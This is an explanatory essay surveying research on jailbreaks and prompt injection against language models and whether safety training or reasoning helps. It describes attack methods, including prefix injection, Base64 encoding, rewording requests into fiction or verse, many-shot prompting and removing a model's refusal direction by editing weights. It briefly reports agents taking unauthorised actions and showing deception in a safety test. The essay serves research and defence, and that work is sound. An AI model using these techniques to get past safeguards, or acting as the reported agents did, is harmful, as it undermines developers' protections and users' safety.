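# Whether safety training can stop attacks made in plain language, and whether reasoning models are easier to argue into harm

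## Semantic attacks, safety training and reasoning models

A semantic attack is an attempt to make a language model misbehave through the meaning of readable text. The text may be a false excuse, a moral argument, or an instruction that a stranger has planted in a web page. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models to decline harmful requests and ignore illegitimate instructions, but people keep finding wordings that get round the training. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) described OpenAI's efforts as "a never-ending battle" in which a new attack followed every fix.

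Two claims about these attacks are now widespread: that providers cannot train models to resist them, and that models that reason at length before answering are easier to argue into harm.

The claim about training drew considerable attention in July 2026, when MIT Technology Review covered a conference paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The article, *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, opens by calling full security impossible and gives the researchers' view that no amount of training will fully solve the problem. Ye was more careful in the interview, speaking of "a real probability" that the problem is "fundamentally unsolvable". The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, wrote in the same month that flaws of this kind "cannot be remediated at the model level". Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt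 Injection Attacks*, hold that resistance "requires fundamental advances in AI science", which leaves room for a cure, though probably not through more of the same training. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* reported a warning from Britain's top cyber agency that the flaw may be permanent.

"Cannot train them away" could mean that some attack will always work, or that training makes little difference, which is a very different claim. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who admires the paper, told MIT Technology Review that "leading models are much harder to prompt-inject now", and credited a mix of training and monitoring. His only doubt was whether this would be enough for highly sensitive uses.

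The claim that reasoning models are easier to jailbreak reached the press in November 2025. Nolan (2025) reported it for Fortune in *AI reasoning models that can ‘think’ are more vulnerable to jailbreak attacks*, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative announced it from the researchers' side in *Smarter, Not Safer* (2025). Both were based on *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, which studies an attack that buries a harmful request under long, harmless puzzles. The attacker doesn't argue with the model, so the headlines go somewhat beyond the experiment if read as a claim about persuasion. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) is closer to a study of argument. It describes models that invent an innocent purpose for a harmful request when the user has offered none. The security writer Bruce Schneier shared that paper with his readers almost a year later, in *Research on Models Engaging in Genie-Like Behavior*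 (Schneier, 2026).

Whether reasoning models are easier to argue into harm also depends on what they are compared with. A reasoning model might be easier to persuade than the same model when its reasoning is cut short, a related model without reasoning training, or the models of two years ago. A company that adds reasoning to a new model usually changes its safety training too, so the last comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

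### Readable text and optimised strings

Some attacks on language models do not depend on the meaning of the text. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety published an automated method for making such attacks, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* introduced to the public. In these attacks, a program tries many combinations of symbols, keeps the ones that make a compliant answer more likely, and attaches the result to a harmful request. The added text is mostly gibberish. When it works, it does so because of quirks in how the model processes those particular symbols.

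A filter can catch gibberish attacks by measuring a text's perplexity, roughly how improbable each word is given the words before it, and blocking anything that scores too high. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) names this as a drawback of optimised strings, along with their tendency to work on one model and fail on others. A false excuse in good English is as probable as a true one, so a filter that blocked it would also block honest people who write much the same thing.

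A semantic attack can be written by a person or a program. Readable attacks from GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that searches for weaknesses in other models, therefore count as semantic. The puzzles in the hijacking study are harder to classify because they are readable, but their length seems to matter more than their meaning.

### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Suppose a developer trained a school's homework assistant never to give out the answers to Friday's quiz. A pupil tells it that the teacher has cancelled the quiz, so sharing the answers would do no harm. If the assistant hands them over, the pupil has jailbroken it with a false pretext.

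In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, not the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page with a recipe for leek soup. The page's owner has added an instruction for any AI that reads it to recommend the owner's cookbook. The assistant's summary praises the cookbook, and the user doesn't know why.

The difference matters for training. The assistant should refuse the pupil's request however the pupil words it, so the developer has to teach the model to recognise what is being asked for. The line about the cookbook would be a good instruction if the user had typed it, so the developer has to teach the model to track where an instruction came from, and the wording may not help. A model could become very good at one of these tasks and stay poor at the other. Writers do not always distinguish the two kinds of attack. Schneier and Raghavan, for instance,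 use "prompt injection" broadly, for tricking a model into doing things its guardrails should prevent.

### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A language model takes in text, predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), adds it to the text, and repeats. The developer first pretrains the model on a huge amount of text from the web, books and code, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Much of that text is harmful, and the model learns from it too.

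A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model of the GPT-3 era, around 2020, might respond to "What is 1+1?" with "What is 2+2?", as if continuing a worksheet. Developers fixed this by training on conversations and inserting role tags, which label each stretch of text by its source. The tags distinguish the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, the assistant's answers, and outside material such as a web page. The model still receives everything as one continuous string. Unlike a person, who can easily tell their own thoughts from someone else's speech, it has only the tags and the text itself to identify the source.

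Safety training is any training that aims to make a model decline harmful requests and ignore illegitimate instructions. Its most common form, according to *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This adjusts the model's weights to make refusals more likely, but doesn't give the model a fixed rule to look up. It changes the probabilities directly for the examples in the training set and only through generalisation for everything else.

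Developers also train on attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, an OpenAI paper of January 2025, set out the mathematics of this. Ordinary training looks for the model *f* with the smallest average loss *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*), where *x* is an input, *y* is the correct response and *L* is a penalty for getting it wrong. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest average of

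max over *t* in *T* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*)), *y*)

where *T* is a set of ways to alter the input without changing what the correct response would be. The penalty now comes from the worst alteration in the set.

For requests in plain language, *T* would have to include every story, excuse and argument that can accompany a harmful request without making it harmless, and nobody can write that list in advance. Developers train on the attacks they know and other people find new ones, which Zaremba and colleagues compare to "whack-a-mole". In her interview with MIT Technology Review, Cui compared it to Bart Simpson at the blackboard, who copies out his promise a hundred times and then misbehaves in some way the promise did not cover.

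### What reasoning adds

A reasoning model has been trained further, often on mathematics and code problems, to write out intermediate steps before it answers or acts. This text is called its chain of thought. According to Ye and colleagues, developers gave it a separate tag because a final answer should be clean and short, while reasoning needs to explore dead ends, and it is hard to reward both in the same stretch of text. Many products have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much of this text the model produces. A higher setting uses more computation per question and usually produces better answers to hard ones.

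The chain of thought is text that the model predicts from, just like the request, so the answer depends on both. If the model writes that the pupil could be lying about the cancelled quiz, it becomes more likely to refuse, and if it writes that teachers do cancel quizzes, it becomes more likely to give the answers. Both points are sensible, so one cannot settle from first principles whether more reasoning helps or hurts. Ye and colleagues add that a model tends to act on the conclusions in its chain of thought without rechecking them. It more or less has to, since reasoning would be useless if the model had to redo it every time.

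### From harmful text to harmful actions

When a model can only write, it causes harm only if a reader acts on the text. In March 2023, OpenAI began to let other companies build ChatGPT into products that browse the internet, and startups began work on assistants that would book flights and fill in calendars. A model that takes actions through tools like these is called an agent, and it can cause harm without a reader acting on its text. Zaremba and colleagues compare agents to self-driving cars, whose mistakes also have immediate consequences in the world, but point out that cars seldom meet an adversary who is trying to cause the mistake. They give the example of Slack AI, an assistant inside a workplace chat program. In 2024 the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could extract confidential data from private Slack channels by planting instructions in a public one.

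Attacks can be even more dangerous when an agent can run code. In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute demonstrated an attack on coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. A user asks the agent to check somebody else's code for security holes, and instructions hidden in the material lead the agent to run the attacker's program on the user's machine. The Hacker News (2026) noted that both agents were in a mode where they approve their own commands, so no person reviewed the commands before they ran. Agents can also take harmful actions without being attacked. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published in August 2026, describes agents that took unauthorised actions online of their own accord during a British safety evaluation.

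### How researchers score an attack

Most of the evidence on both claims is reported as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. To measure this for a jailbreak, researchers apply the attack to a set of harmful requests, often a public one such as StrongREJECT or HarmBench. They usually collect several responses per request, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A judge then grades every response. The judge is usually another language model with a scoring guide, since there are too many responses for people to read. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold, the minimum grade at which a response counts as harmful.

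The threshold can do a lot of work. Suppose a judge grades twenty responses from 1 to 5 (the numbers are invented):

| Grade | What the response contains | Responses | Success rate if this grade and above count as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A complete answer to the harmful request | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | Some usable detail | 2 | 20% |
| 3 | General information, nothing usable | 4 | 40% |
| 2 | A refusal with some background | 4 | 60% |
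| 1 | A flat refusal | 8 | (not used) |

The same twenty responses can give a rate anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on where the researchers set the threshold. Zaremba and colleagues report that human evaluators often could not agree on ambiguous cases either. When a request asks for help with plagiarism, for example, it can be unclear whether a response merely describes how people plagiarise or gives enough detail to help someone do it.

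Prompt injections can be much easier to score. In one of the OpenAI tests, researchers gave a model a factual question and a web page that contained both the answer and planted instructions to output the word "COMPROMISED". Graders only had to check whether the word appeared, and the human graders and the grading model agreed every time.

The measured rate also depends on which requests are tested. *Intent Laundering* (2026) suggests that many test sets may use such loaded words that a model can refuse on the vocabulary alone, which would make it look safer than it is. A low rate may also reflect over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score zero and be useless, so the rate is more informative alongside a measure of over-refusal.

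An attacker's chance of success also grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 5%, that is about 64% after twenty attempts and over 99% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A model may refuse some requests however they are phrased, while a patient attacker learns from each failure and adjusts the next attempt, which makes it an adaptive attack. Ye and colleagues attribute much of the gap between good benchmark scores and poor results against skilled people to fixed test sets, which largely contain attacks that models have already learned to catch.

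## How refusals are trained and why rewording gets past them

Besides the harmful requests paired with refusals, refusal training needs a set of harmless requests paired with helpful answers, because a model that sees only refusals will end up refusing everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training loss as

α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, answer)

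where ℓ is the penalty for one example, which grows as the model gives the desired reply a lower probability. Training adjusts the weights to bring the total down. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals weigh against the answers. A high α should make the model harder to jailbreak but more prone to over-refusal.

Some developers add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a grader rewards the good ones. OpenAI did this for its reasoning model o3. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), the reward depended on whether the model was right to refuse or comply, based on the request alone. The model was supposed to comply fully with safe requests and refuse unsafe ones, with no option in between.

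A model can learn to refuse from a small set of examples. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 800 illegal instructions and 2,500 helpful ones, then repeated the experiment with 5,000 illegal and 30,000 helpful ones. Even the smaller set taught the model to refuse plainly worded illegal requests. It did much worse when the requests were in the past tense, came with persuasive arguments, or used jailbreaks shared online.

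The researchers then drew up to 128 answers to each request and counted an attack as a failure if even one answer was safe. By that count, attack success fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that refusal training fails to bring it out. But a model that refused only 3% of the time, independently on each draw, would give at least one safe answer in 128 about 98% of the time. The result therefore shows that the model can still refuse under attack, which is a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion.

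### Harm and the words that go with it

A model can lower its training loss by using any feature that separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because the loss doesn't specify why a request should be refused. Wording often separates the examples about as well as harm does.

Xue and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4o to strip the harm out of each harmful training request and leave the rest alone. A request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one legally and retrieve them. They then ran refusal training on a Llama 3 model that somebody had previously "uncensored". Before the training, it refused 4% of the harmless twins. Afterwards, with α at 0.2, it refused 71%. When the researchers rephrased the twins to be less like the original requests, the figure dropped to 45%. The model had evidently tied refusal in part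 to filing cabinets. (With α at 1 it refused every twin, but that setting leaves out the harmless examples altogether, so the result is less informative.)

The choice of harmless examples mattered a great deal. The model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems when trained with about 22,000 general-purpose instructions, but only 1% when trained with 248 harmless twins instead. The twins gave somewhat less protection against harmful requests. On one test set, attacks succeeded 8% of the time with the twins and 1% with the general instructions, compared with 86% before any training. Commercial models don't refuse arithmetic, so the experiment exaggerates the problem, but it shows that a model learns the difference between harm and its usual wording only if the examples require it to.

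*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) argues that the problem begins earlier, in pretraining, when the model learns similar representations for harmful requests and harmless requests that merely sound harmful. On this account, whatever refusal training teaches the model about the harmful requests carries over to the harmless ones. The two accounts fit together fairly well, with pretraining placing the requests close together and refusal training doing too little to separate them.

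The same weakness lets harmful requests through. For example, Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the specifications of a circuit that sets off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it opened by asking how to light the charge, although both versions asked for the same information.

OpenAI responded by grading the reply instead of the request. For GPT-5, the reward became *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* scores how helpful the reply is and *s* how safe, both from 0 to 1. A dangerous reply has *s* = 0, so it gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is. A flat refusal scores low because it is unhelpful, so the model does best by giving whatever part of the answer is safe. This way, the grader no longer has to guess the user's intent from the wording.

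In a controlled comparison where only the training method differed, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, against 87% for the model trained to refuse. The improvement in severity was larger, with a third fewer replies in the reviewers' worst category. But the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and few ordinary users keep rewording a request until something works, so the comparison is a weak test of that kind of attack.

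### Training against the worst rewording

Adversarial training is meant to defend against such users directly. Its objective, given earlier, uses the penalty for the worst alteration in *T*, the set of alterations that leave the correct response unchanged. For the request to steal the documents, training would search for the rewording most effective against the model and adjust the model to refuse even that one.

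For images, researchers can define *T* by measurement, for example as every change that moves no pixel's brightness by more than a fixed amount. Language has no comparable measure, because changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, while a complete rewrite can leave it just as harmful. Zaremba and colleagues point out that a safety policy lets a developer check whether a given rewording still calls for a refusal, but offers no efficient way to search for the rewordings that matter. Checking every version is infeasible even for simple substitutions. A twenty-word request with five possible choices for each word has about 95 trillion versions, not counting those that add a story or an excuse.

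A developer trains the model on a sample of *T*, and the model has to generalise to the rest. How well it does this depends on what the sample contains and what the model learns from it. (There are some formal proofs on the separate question of whether any amount of training could cover the rest.)

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, and most later work starts from this explanation.

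Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and an attacker can write a request that forces a choice between them. One attack tells the model to open its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. A refusal is then very unlikely, because refusals rarely follow warm agreement in text on the web, so the model answers. Replacing the agreement with a plain "Hello!" stopped the attack from working on GPT-4. Another attack forbids the words that refusals usually contain. Reversing those rules to encourage an apology produced no harmful answers. Both attacks therefore worked because of what their instructions said, not merely because they added text to the request.

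Mismatched generalisation arises because pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training. During pretraining, GPT-4 learned to follow instructions written in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. Its safety training probably contained no Base64, so it answered encoded requests that it would have refused in English. A milder version of the attack replaces a sensitive word with a rarer synonym, such as "pilfer" for "steal", that the model understands but may not have learned to refuse.

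Wei and colleagues used these two principles to design new attacks, which they tested on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 harmful requests taken from the companies' own safety testing and on over 96% of a larger set. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality, so these rates measure how often the models failed to refuse more than how useful their answers would be to a criminal.

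They also predicted from this that making models larger would not remove competing objectives, because the conflict lies in what the developer rewards, and that it might worsen mismatched generalisation by adding abilities that safety training had never covered. They therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Later researchers have mostly refined the scheme. One training method that Xue and colleagues test counters the enthusiastic opening by placing a few words of agreement before each refusal in the training data, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to agree. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends mismatched generalisation to combined attacks, arguing that a model can resist several techniques one at a time and still fail when an attacker uses them together.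 The o3 example doesn't quite fit either kind of failure, because some requests contain too little evidence of intent for anyone to classify them. A model that has to judge such requests will sometimes be wrong, however well it generalises.

### Removing the trigger words

If models refuse largely because of wording, removing the loaded words should prevent most refusals. *Intent Laundering* tested this in February 2026. The paper reports that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets of harmful requests, are full of phrases that real attackers would avoid, such as "without getting caught". Many of the requests were also near-copies of one another. At a moderate similarity threshold, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with 94% of an equally large set of mathematics problems.

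Their method replaces words in a request that have bad connotations with neutral or descriptive ones. It also moves the request into a fictional setting, such as a game world, and replaces the people and institutions with fictional ones, but keeps every detail that would carry over to real life. GPT-5.1 rewrote the requests, using eight worked examples as a guide. If a model refused or gave an answer too abstract to use, GPT-5.1 could look at its failed versions and try again, which makes the later rounds an adaptive attack.

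The team tested ten models on each set. Nine were the same throughout: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2. The tenth was Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the first two sets and Claude Sonnet 4 on the third. These are the average attack success rates:

| Test set | Requests | Original wording | First rewrite | Final round of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
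| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

No individual model was robust to the rewrites. On StrongREJECT, Claude Sonnet 4 did best against the first rewrite, but its failure rate rose from 1% to 74%. GPT-4o refused all the original AdvBench requests but failed on 81% of them once they were reworded. The researchers developed their method on the first two sets only, so the StrongREJECT result suggests that the method does not depend on quirks of those two.

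The scoring was stricter for the rewrites than for the originals, since an answer to a rewrite had to be both unsafe and practical in the real world, which makes the rise more convincing. But GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the answers. The reported rates also combine the effects of changing the words and changing the scene. A fictional setting is itself a well-known jailbreak, so the whole rise can't be attributed to the missing trigger words. The researchers mostly switched reasoning off or set it low, so the study is poor evidence about models that think before they answer.

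Removing every sign of bad intent from a request also changes what a model can know about the user, since a question about a game world might come from a gamer. The adversarial training objective includes a rewrite in *T* only if refusal is still the right response, and people could disagree about that for some of these requests. However, the judge found nearly all the unsafe answers usable in real life, so a developer who grades the reply, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, would still count them as failures.

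### The same requests in verse

A late 2025 study, *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing style by itself. The researchers had the model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard industry benchmark into poems that kept the original task. They gave both versions to 25 models from nine providers, with one attempt per request and no follow-up. The prose versions succeeded 8% of the time and the poems 43%. Twenty poems that the researchers wrote by hand succeeded 62% of the time.

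These rates are not comparable with those from *Intent Laundering*. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and could mark an answer unsafe just for engaging willingly with a harmful request, even if the answer had no practical use. The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable because the same judges applied the same rule to both.

The conversion to verse also asked for imagery and metaphor, which would tend to remove loaded words. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of metre from the effects of metaphor, unusual vocabulary or storytelling, so the poems may work for much the same reason as the requests reworded to avoid loaded words. The study does show that an attack can succeed without a clever argument or several turns of conversation.

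The effect of verse varied widely between providers. It raised the attack success rate by 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models and 57 for Google's, but by only 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 was slightly safer when requests were in verse than in prose. A company can evidently make a model much less sensitive to this kind of rewording, though the study does not show what OpenAI and Anthropic did differently. An attacker who revised the poems after each refusal might also have done better against their models.

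Within some families, the smaller models refused more often. GPT-5 failed to refuse two of the twenty handwritten poems, GPT-5 mini one and GPT-5 nano none, so each model differed from the next by only one poem. Wei and colleagues would predict this pattern if the small models couldn't decipher the metaphors. Bisconti and colleagues suggest instead that small models fall back on refusal when an input puzzles them. A model's size mattered less than its provider.

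### The refusal direction

The evidence so far comes from what models write, but researchers can also look inside a model whose weights are public. As the model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction, where the model is about to begin its reply. With μ as the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν as the average for the harmless ones, they computed

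*r* = μ − ν

This difference of means points from the typical harmless instruction to the typical harmful one. Each layer and token position gives a different candidate direction. The researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best while disturbing other behaviour least, and called it the refusal direction.

To remove it, they shrink *r* to length 1, call the result *r̂*, and replace every activation *x* with

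*x*′ = *x* − *r̂*(*r̂*ᵀ*x*)

The term *r̂*ᵀ*x* measures how far *x* extends along the refusal direction. The subtraction sets this to zero and leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. In a two-dimensional example with *r̂* = (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). To strengthen refusal, they add *r* to the activations at one layer.

Across 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, removing the refusal direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The models lost little general ability without the direction. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test after the removal, compared with 79.9% before.

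Later work complicates the idea of a single direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for eleven kinds of non-compliance, including refusals of harmful requests, replies to unclear questions and admissions that the model lacks some ability. Most pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Yet pushing a model along any of the eleven raised refusals in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of several other kinds in place. The original finding therefore holds up reasonably well for harmful requests in these models. Wollschläger and colleagues raised a stronger challenge in 2025, according to *Minionese* (2026), when they found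 that whole families of directions can each control refusal.

### If refusal hangs on one signal

This matters most immediately for models with public weights, because anyone can make the same subtraction permanent by editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues report doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. An attacker who can edit the weights doesn't need clever wording, so training the model to resist such wording won't stop them. The edit doesn't always remove refusals completely, though. With Llama 2's standard system prompt (its standing instructions), the edited 70B model complied with 4% of harmful requests, compared with 63% without the prompt.

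The user of a closed model can't edit its activations directly but can still change them through text. Arditi and colleagues found that a gibberish suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of a harmless request, although they examined just one suffix on one small model. Long stretches of reasoning may also weaken this signal, as a later section describes. The idea that ordinary excuses and arguments do the same is more speculative.

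A refusal that rests on one signal is not necessarily easy to talk away. The removal experiments show that someone with access to the model's internals can disable refusal by removing that signal, but they do not measure how well the model recognizes harmful requests. *Intent Laundering* and the verse study are better evidence on that.

A model's inner workings may help to show which failure a given attack exploits. *Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who in 2025 separated a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, and found that a model can still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses the refusal. That looks like competing objectives, in which the model recognises the harm but complies anyway. If a rewording kept the harmfulness signal from rising at all, mismatched generalisation would be the better explanation. A developer would need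 to tie refusal more closely to recognised harm in the first case, and to train the model to recognise harm better in the second.

*HARC* (2026) proposes training that couples a model's harmfulness and refusal directions. It found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two diverge most in the late layers, and it hypothesizes that some jailbreaks succeed by suppressing refusal there, whether or not the harm signal is present. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that, in a one-billion-parameter model, training on refusals with varied openings can spread the refusal signal over more dimensions and weaken attacks that remove it. The signal may therefore be narrow partly because so many refusals in the training data begin with the same few words.

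The largest models may not share this structure. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) notes that the single direction is an empirical finding that has been shown only for the models researchers have tested, and Arditi and colleagues gave the same caution about proprietary systems. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares recent open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Olmo and Mistral families with their predecessors, and finds that abliteration, the hobbyists' name for removing refusals, has "not uniformly" become harder.

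## Whether any amount of training could rule out every attack

A developer can train on only some of the ways to reword a harmful request, so gaps may remain however long the training goes on. Several groups have tried to prove that some gaps will always remain. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023), Wolf, Avnery and colleagues argue that if a model has any chance of behaving badly, some prompt will bring the behaviour out. They say that training the model to behave badly less often only makes the necessary prompt longer.

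### A model as a mixture of two authors

Wolf and colleagues treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text. One source behaves badly and has a small weight α, and the other behaves well and has weight 1 − α. The probability that the model gives to a document *s* is then

P(*s*) = α · P₋(*s*) + (1 − α) · P₊(*s*)

It is as if the model picked one of two authors before starting to write, and a reader had to work out from the text so far which one it was. A prompt is the beginning of the document. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the bad author is at work after the prompt *s* are

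α/(1 − α) × P₋(*s*)/P₊(*s*)

The first factor is the odds before anyone has typed anything. The second is how much likelier the bad author was to write this prompt than the good one. Suppose that each sentence of the attack adds β to the logarithm of the odds. After *n* sentences, the log-odds are

*n*β − ln((1 − α)/α)

This reaches zero, which means even odds, when *n* = ln((1 − α)/α)/β. Here is the number of sentences for some illustrative values:

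| Weight of bad behaviour (α) | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.7 | 6.9 | 69 |
| One in a million | 1.4 | 14 | 138 |
| One in a billion | 2.1 | 21 | 207 |

With β at 0.1, training that cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, but it only doubles the length of the attack needed, from 69 sentences to 138. Lowering β would help much more, because halving it also doubles the length, whatever α is.

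The real value of β may be higher than 0.1, which would be worse for the developer. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at 5 to 20 for models in the Llama family and ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, so an attack should need only one to six sentences. To test this, they trained a model to make disagreeable statements and fed its output to the ordinary chat version of Llama 2 13B. The chat model started making disagreeable statements after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt at the start delayed this by about one sentence. But disagreeable statements are a mild kind of harm, and Llama 2 is a 2023 model, so we can't infer much from these numbers about how current models respond to dangerous requests.

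The proof needs a fixed α above zero that works for documents of every length. A standard language model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, but that isn't enough to guarantee such an α. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence one time in a thousand, regardless of what came before. The probability of ten bad sentences in a row is one in 10³⁰, and it keeps falling toward zero as the run gets longer, so no fixed α above zero fits. An attacker could fill the prompt with bad text and the chance of a bad reply would still be one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't cover this model because it applies to models in which bad text makes further bad text more likely, and it doesn't show that training must leave that tendency in place.

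The proof also assumes that β doesn't shrink as the prompt gets longer, and the calculations assume that training doesn't reduce it. The early evidence on training was discouraging. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained version, perhaps because nasty text differs more from the usual output of a pleasant model. They conjectured that safety training lowers α but raises β.

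### Whether training can stop examples from working

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, ran what amounts to a test of this on larger models. They filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and put the real request at the end. Against Claude 2.0, the attack never worked with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. They measured how unlikely the model found a harmful reply, using the average negative logarithm of its probability, and found that this fell with the number of examples *n* roughly as

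*C* · *n*^(−*s*) + *K*

*C* sets how unlikely the harmful reply is to begin with, and *s* sets how quickly it becomes more likely as examples are added. If *K* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where *C* sets the intercept and *s* sets the slope.

Ordinary safety training and training on versions of the attack with up to ten examples both raised the intercept but did not change the slope. The trained models were less likely to give a harmful reply to a single request, but every additional example still helped the attacker.

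Raising the intercept does provide some protection. With *K* at zero, reaching a given level *T* takes (*C*/*T*)^(1/*s*) examples, so doubling *C* multiplies the number needed by 4 if *s* is 0.5, and by about a thousand if *s* is 0.1. Anil and colleagues accept that this "might suffice" for models that can read only a limited amount of text, but they worried that an attacker could undo the gain by combining the examples with another jailbreak.

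Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, came to a similar view using a formula much like the mixture above. They compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning and found that tuning lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but not the model's ability to pick it up from examples in the prompt. They don't claim that models apply Bayes' rule, since other curves fitted the data about as well. In small models trained from scratch on artificial data, a little further training mainly changed the starting probabilities, but enough of it also suppressed the unwanted behaviour itself, and larger models needed more. The researchers suggest that developers may simply use too little computing for instruction tuning compared with pretraining, in which case the result would reflect current practice and not a limit on training.

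In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) got the opposite result from the 2024 experiment. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary, and others contained attacks with up to several dozen examples, followed by a proper reply. Half of the attacks used imitation role tags instead of real ones. The training made the slope much flatter on all four test sets and eliminated it on some. In one test, after 48 examples of an assistant insulting the user, the original model replied appropriately only 3% to 4% of the time, while the retrained model did so at least 97% of the time. The retrained model could still learn a harmless task from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests than the original.

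Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the imitation tags. Their attacks were also longer than the ten-example ones that Anil and colleagues trained on, which may have helped. The model was small and could read only about 8,000 tokens. On one test set some slope remained, and they estimate that the attack would start to work again at around 256 examples, four times as many as the model could fit. Still, if one training method flattens the slope and another doesn't, the slope depends at least partly on how the developer trains the model.

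There is also some evidence that β is not constant. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fits the learning curves of Llama 3.1 8B with a formula in which each further example counts for less than the one before. This can greatly change the number of sentences an attacker needs. If *n* sentences added 0.1 × √*n* to the log-odds instead of 0.1 × *n*, the attacker would need about 4,800 sentences when α is one in a thousand and 19,000 when it is one in a million. Once α fell below about one in five billion, the attacker would need more than 50,000 sentences, which is too many for a model that can read only that number.

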